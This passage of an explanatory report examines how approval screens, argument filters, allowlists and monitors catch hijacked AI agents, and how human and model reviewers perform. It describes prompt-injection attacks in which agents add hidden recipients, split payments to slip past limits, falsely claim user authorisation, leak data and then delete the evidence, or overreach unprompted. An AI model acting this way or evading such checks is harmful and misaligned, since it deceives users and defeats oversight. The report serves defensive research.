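| Microsoft's design | The application | No | Leaves the display and request limits to the developer |
| Agent Payments Protocol | The trusted surface | Yes | Sample card shows a name instead of the identifier |
| Consent Integrity | Software outside the agent | No | Assumes a tamper-proof screen and no way around it |

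### Offering the agent fewer fields

A developer could give the agent a mail tool without a bcc argument, so that there would be no blind copy for Sam to overlook. A gateway with a closed list of allowed arguments would reject any call that included one. Sam would have to add legitimate blind copies himself in his mail program. The agent could still put a stranger in cc, or next to Dana in "to". A tool that accepts only one address in total would prevent both, but it couldn't send an email to a whole team.

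The approach works best for fields that people rarely need. Few users would miss having an agent set a different reply address or change what calendar guests may edit. A sharing tool could offer only read access for named people, and users could create public links themselves in Google Drive's own window.

A recipient allowlist restricts which addresses the agent may enter instead of which fields it may fill in. If the agent may write only to addresses at example.com, the copy to example.net fails. But someone has to maintain the list and add every new customer or supplier. It also doesn't stop an attacker who is already on it, such as a dishonest colleague or Lee, the buyer who wanted Sam's lowest price.

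According to the European Commission, European payment rules similarly let a provider skip extra authentication for a payee on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, but require it when the customer creates or changes the list. An agent's allowlist needs the same protection, because a hijacked agent that could edit the list would add the stranger first.

A milder option is to warn Sam, without blocking anything, when he has never written to a recipient. An earlier email from that recipient shouldn't turn the warning off, since an attacker can easily email him first.

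### Screening each value

Software can also examine the values in each call and remove those that don't belong. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) describes a filter that checks where a value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the receiving tool is an appropriate destination. Fixed rules then determine whether to keep the value, ask the user about it, or remove it from the call.

Under these rules, a stranger's address that Sam never mentioned should be hidden, and the email would go only to Dana. An address for Dana that the agent found in the mailbox would probably lead to a question, because Sam didn't supply it. The tests covered neither case. They measured how often agents volunteered private details to services such as hotels, shops and clinics when no attacker was involved.

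Fu and Fu tested four models on 120 invented tasks. With the filter, the rate at which private values went out without authorisation fell from 84% to 9% on standard tasks and from 76% to 6% on high-risk ones. On tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers, it fell from 84% to 3%.

The filter sent about a fifth of all values to the user for confirmation. Agents completed 97% of tasks when a simulated user approved all of these values and about 93% when the user rejected them all. Of the filter's remaining errors, 43% were values it should have released and 39% were unnecessary questions. Models given only an instruction to protect privacy leaked no more than agents using the filter, but they completed just 48–87% of tasks.

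*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) goes further and rewrites values. The software might replace a clinic's street address with the name of the city before sending it to a weather service. It also removes optional fields that contain private data. A bcc argument is normally optional and an email address counts as private data, so the rule might delete the stranger's address, but it might also delete one that Sam wanted. Prompt injection is outside the design's scope, and the experiments didn't test this.

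Across 307 calls by three models, ToolMinimize reduced the researchers' measure of privacy exposure by 81–92%. But when they ran 20 tasks to completion against simulated services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map searches that had lost the addresses they needed. The software also altered two of 20 harmless requests. Its basic version doesn't remove private details from the body of an email. An added check by GPT-4o does, but it takes about 0.8 seconds per call.

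A filter that changes a call has to run before the gateway builds the card and the digest. Otherwise Sam would approve one version of the email and the filter would then produce another.

| Measure | What happens to the added blind copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mail tool without bcc | The call fails | The agent can't send legitimate blind copies |
| Mail tool with one recipient | The call fails | The agent can't write to groups |
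| Recipient allowlist | The call fails unless the address is listed | Somebody has to add each new contact |
| ArguShield | Probably removed | Extra questions, and some needed values go missing |
| ToolMinimize | Possibly removed | 4 of 20 completed tasks gave wrong results |
| ASU's card | Sam sees it in the title | Sam has to read the card |

### Changes and actions that no card shows

ASU's guarantee ends when the gateway hands the email to another program, so a malicious connector like postmark-mcp could still add a blind copy. The mail provider could in principle detect the extra recipient through ASU's alternative mode, in which the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, and the service that carries out the action checks the token. The provider would compare the digest with the email it received, much as a merchant in the Agent Payments Protocol checks the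 approved checkout. But the provider would have to support such tokens, and it would need the email's arguments in the form the gateway used.

The card also can't help with actions that the policy allows without approval. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, these included fetching a web page, which can leak data through the page's address. Copilot Cowork's unprompted messages to its own user were another example. Small payments can also get through. An agent that split $500 into ten payments of $50 succeeded when the policy checked each payment separately, but failed when the policy also limited the total over ten minutes.

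In another test, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to change its stored memory, and the policy allowed the change without approval. A hijacked agent could use such a change to save a false address for Dana. When Sam later asked it to email her, the card would correctly show where the email was going, but the address would not be Dana's.

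## Whether reviewers catch an altered field

ASU's card puts a stranger's address in the title, but Sam still has to read the card and refuse. Researchers have tested language models, simulated people and real people as reviewers. The models caught almost every attack when they saw the real call, while the people missed many.

### The blind-copy test

Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine vendors the job of approving an agent's actions. Some products already use a model for this, including Claude in Auto mode.

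One test used the team's example of a report emailed to the boss, in which the agent's description omits an added blind copy. Each of the 15 models saw the user's request with either the agent's description or ASU's card. All of them approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the card. One model's stated reason for approving was that the action matched the request exactly. When shown the card, it gave as its reason for refusing that the user had never asked for the blind-copied recipient.

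The narrated view contained nothing to catch, so a careful person would have approved it too. The result for the card is more informative, though the test was easier than Sam's case in one way. The user had typed the boss's full address, so the models could also check the main recipient, whereas Sam wrote only "Dana".

### Twenty-three attacks and eleven harmless requests

The full experiment had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that might look suspicious, such as a large payment the user intended. Each model judged every request in three forms: the agent's description alone, the card with that description in a box marked as untrusted, and the card without the box. With four runs of each, this made 6,120 decisions.

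The models refused 30% of attacks with the agent's description and 98% with the card. Every model improved, and the weakest refused 90% with the card.

Three of the attacks added a recipient, in Bcc, in Cc or next to the requested address. The models caught all of these on the card but none from the description. They caught 96% of web and email domains with look-alike characters from the description, because the agent repeated the suspicious domain in it. Detection from the card was lowest, at 88%, for plausible substitutions such as an account number with swapped digits. None of the published examples changes a reply address, a calendar guest or a sharing permission.

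The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real message bodies. Only the card displayed that text. The models gave the placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, which is a sensible objection to an email for one's boss. Without those, they would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, because the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

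When the models could see the real call, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions.

### Simulated approvers

The team had no human participants, so it also wrote programs that imitate people with particular habits. One compares every detail of the card with what the task requires, which no real person would do reliably. Another reads only the main fields and misses some differences at rates the team assumed, such as 20% for a changed name before the @ and 5% for a plainly different domain. A third treats the agent's words as true whenever they are on the screen.

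The programs reviewed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack from AgentDojo.

| Simulated approver | What the agent wrote | Screen | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every detail | False description | Narrated view | 54% |
| Compares every detail | False description | Full card | 3% |
| Trusts the agent | False description | Narrated view | 54% |
| Trusts the agent | False description | Full card with the agent's explanation | 54% |
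| Trusts the agent | False description | Full card without the explanation | 5% |
| Reads the main fields | Honest description | Payee and amount only | 20% |
| Reads the main fields | Honest description | Full card | 6% |

A screen with only the payee and amount did worse because it left out email subjects, message bodies and extra recipients. An approver who trusted the agent did no better with the full card than with the narrated view until the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The language models did fine with the explanation, so whether to display it depends on the reviewer.

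These percentages depend on reviewer habits that the researchers chose, and Kodathala and colleagues say that none of their results shows how often people catch attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) also assumed how a reviewer would behave when it simulated human review of actions that untrusted content might have influenced. In one attack setting, the simulated review cut the attack success rate from 23.1% to 8.7%.

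### Many requests in one session

A hijacked agent can also make repeated requests. In the flooding test, it made up to 30 different malicious requests in one session. When ASU's limits were off, at least one always got past the simulated approver who reads the main fields.

ASU allows one pending card per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits on, the attack still succeeded 45–60% of the time. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the problem each time, then even with the lockout, three independent attempts still give the attacker roughly a 49% chance of at least one approval. Thirty attempts would give more than 99%.

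Asking Sam to approve fewer actions might keep him more alert. The researchers simulated this by making each prompt in a session raise the chance that the approver would accept the next one. Under their middle setting, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. Requiring approval only for payment amounts and new payees reduced the rate to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded were actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The best policy depended on how quickly the approver was assumed to tire.

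Standing permissions had opposite effects on different approvers. In one attack, the hijacked agent tried to send status emails to a new recipient. ASU's "allow similar" option reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero against the approver who reads the main fields, because the permission covered only the original recipient. Against a careless approver, who accepts 30% of requests without reading them, the option raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click could authorise several later emails.

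### An invoice report that no single field gives away

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harm that even a perfect list of arguments would not reveal. In its example, a user has an agent check the invoices from a company's suppliers and then report to an outside auditor, who may see only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

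The user did want to send the auditor a report, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. ASU's card would display all of this accurately. As with the price hidden in Lee's report, the agent put the forbidden data into the file in an earlier step, but here a reviewer who opened the file would see the data. To catch the problem, a reviewer who read only the approval screen would need to know what the user had forbidden and what the agent had put in the file.

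Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because someone can see it only by connecting the pending action with earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the call itself. Sam's added blind copy would normally be a local violation.

Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is meant to show the reviewer how the pending call relates to the earlier steps and the user's original restriction. It quotes the restriction, lists the steps and shows the exact call, with the combined effect stated just above the buttons. For the invoices, the reviewer reads there that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor, and can open the steps that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide.

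### Eighty people and four screens

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported a test of this screen with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
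|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Original restriction and full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Ledger with the combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests, but they took longer and refused slightly more legitimate ones. Although the ledger and log screens contained the same facts, the ledger group was somewhat faster and answered more questions about the situation correctly (82% against 77%).

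It is uncertain whether the ledger prevents more unsafe approvals than the log. After adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

The benefit of showing exact arguments is also uncertain. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval from an increase of about 1 point to a reduction of 24 points, and this interval is too narrow because the calculation treats all the decisions as independent. The 22.5-point difference between the short description and the full log is large enough that it is probably not due to chance.

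Volunteers approved 10 of 40 local violations with the log and 7 of 40 with the ledger, even though the evidence was in the call itself. They approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations with the log and 22 of 80 with the ledger. The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30 such requests. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several other files.

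Only 20 users saw each screen, and the team didn't preregister its analysis. The paper doesn't report results for blind copies separately. No published study seems to have measured how many people refuse an added blind copy shown on an approval screen.

### Finding the combined effect automatically

The volunteers saw statements that the researchers had prepared. In a real product, software would have to work out the combined effect, and the team tested a monitor that does this. The monitor records the calls an agent actually makes and tracks where each file came from. If z′ is a new file, z₁ to zₖ are the inputs the agent read to write it, and L is a file's recorded history, the rule is:

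```
L(z′)  ⊇  L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)
```

The new file inherits the history of every input, so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoices. A legitimate file of totals would have the same link, so the monitor has to check how the agent derived the file as well as what it read. The monitor then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if part of the history is missing.

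The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and classed 6 as unknown. It raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could also block actions, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, completed 6 unsafe actions in 120 malicious runs instead of 52. The agent finished 100 of 120 ordinary tasks instead of 104.

These results depend on a complete record. When the researchers removed some of it, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and blocking the unknown cases reduced completion of ordinary tasks to 77%. A confident but wrong statement on the screen could also mislead the reviewer. The researchers recommend testing this but haven't done so.

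### People who were not expecting an attack

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied 303 people who thought they were just doing office tasks with an agent. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, and an attacker had compromised the agent in every scenario. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

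| Warning | Share who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder next to every answer | 20.0% |
| A dialog that interrupted the work after suspicious output | 25.0% |

With only the notice at the start, 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

In the email scenario, a malicious message made the agent leak private information in an automatic reply and then delete the reply. Only 9.3% of participants noticed something when shown the opening notice, and 15% when shown the interrupting dialog. In a web search scenario, the same dialog raised the share from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a person can check a search result more quickly than an email. This supports putting every recipient in the card's title, where Sam doesn't have to look for them.

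Some people who missed the attack said the warnings made them feel safer, because they took them as a sign of a well-designed system.

The study measured whether participants noticed, not whether they refused, and the agent in the email scenario never asked for approval. The comparison between warnings should also be read with some caution, because the paper gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in its text but 183, 60 and 60 in its tables.

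A larger test, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), did use approval prompts. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked six commands that the check had allowed.

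The testers also got worse as a session went on, while the automated check did not. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A dangerous command is also different from an extra email address, which many people would probably find easier to understand. But the dangerous text was on the testers' screens, and a trusted card can only guarantee that the text is shown.

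When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past Anthropic's automated check, 12% succeeded, and 7% still did after Anthropic improved the check. In October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. For many of those users, a model may now review actions that a person would previously have approved.

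### Approving an action in plain view

People also approve unrequested actions whose descriptions they have presumably read. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. The screen described each one in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

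The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40.3%). They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers wouldn't mind. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. But 12 people also let the agent read private messages, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

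The agent in this study overreached without any attacker, so a false address might have worried people more. But the blind copy in Sam's email goes to records@example.net, which sounds like an ordinary archive. Sam could read the address, assume the agent had a good reason for it, and approve.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, so choosing "ask" gave them little protection. The rate isn't directly comparable with the 40.3%, because people who chose "never" didn't get a prompt and Yan recruited extra participants only for this group.

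### Why the models did so much better

The models' improvement from 30% to 98% and the volunteers' improvement from 45% to 57% don't measure the same change, because the experiments presented different problems. Kodathala and colleagues tested attacks that were visible in the call, but the agent's description often left out the detail that mattered. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, two-thirds of the unsafe requests were cumulative, so reviewers couldn't identify them from the exact arguments alone. The screen with exact arguments also didn't repeat the user's original restriction.

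But the attacks are only part of the difference. The volunteers approved a quarter of local violations even with a full log, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands shown in plain text. A model processes the whole card each time and judges it without having gone through 50 earlier prompts. The models were also instructed to approve only what the user had asked for, while Sam would probably be thinking about other work.

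In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission when an action matched their request. An email that sends Dana the right report matches Sam's request almost perfectly, even if the reply address is false. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors without any visible failure. When they missed these errors, they were often still highly confident, because they had run general checks that couldn't reveal them.

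In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. They did better than people working alone in 10 of 16 tasks, and equally well in four. But when a website hid important information, only a third of the supervisors avoided the manipulation. Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent had selected.

More encouragingly, participants in the same study almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order. But they were in a short research session with few prompts, whereas Claude Code users see many prompts and approve 97% of them. Those users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, though probably often because they want a different plan, not because they see a danger.

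Reviewing an agent's plans may prevent some bad actions, but it is less clear that this helps people catch the rest. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in a study of 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they became visible. A plan to "email the report to Dana" would also look the same whether or not the agent added a blind copy.

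Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. The ledger group refused 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, if Sam reviewed 1,000 emails and an attacker had altered one, he would refuse about 142 legitimate emails and have a 76% chance of stopping the altered one. He would soon become less strict, which would make him less likely to catch the altered email.
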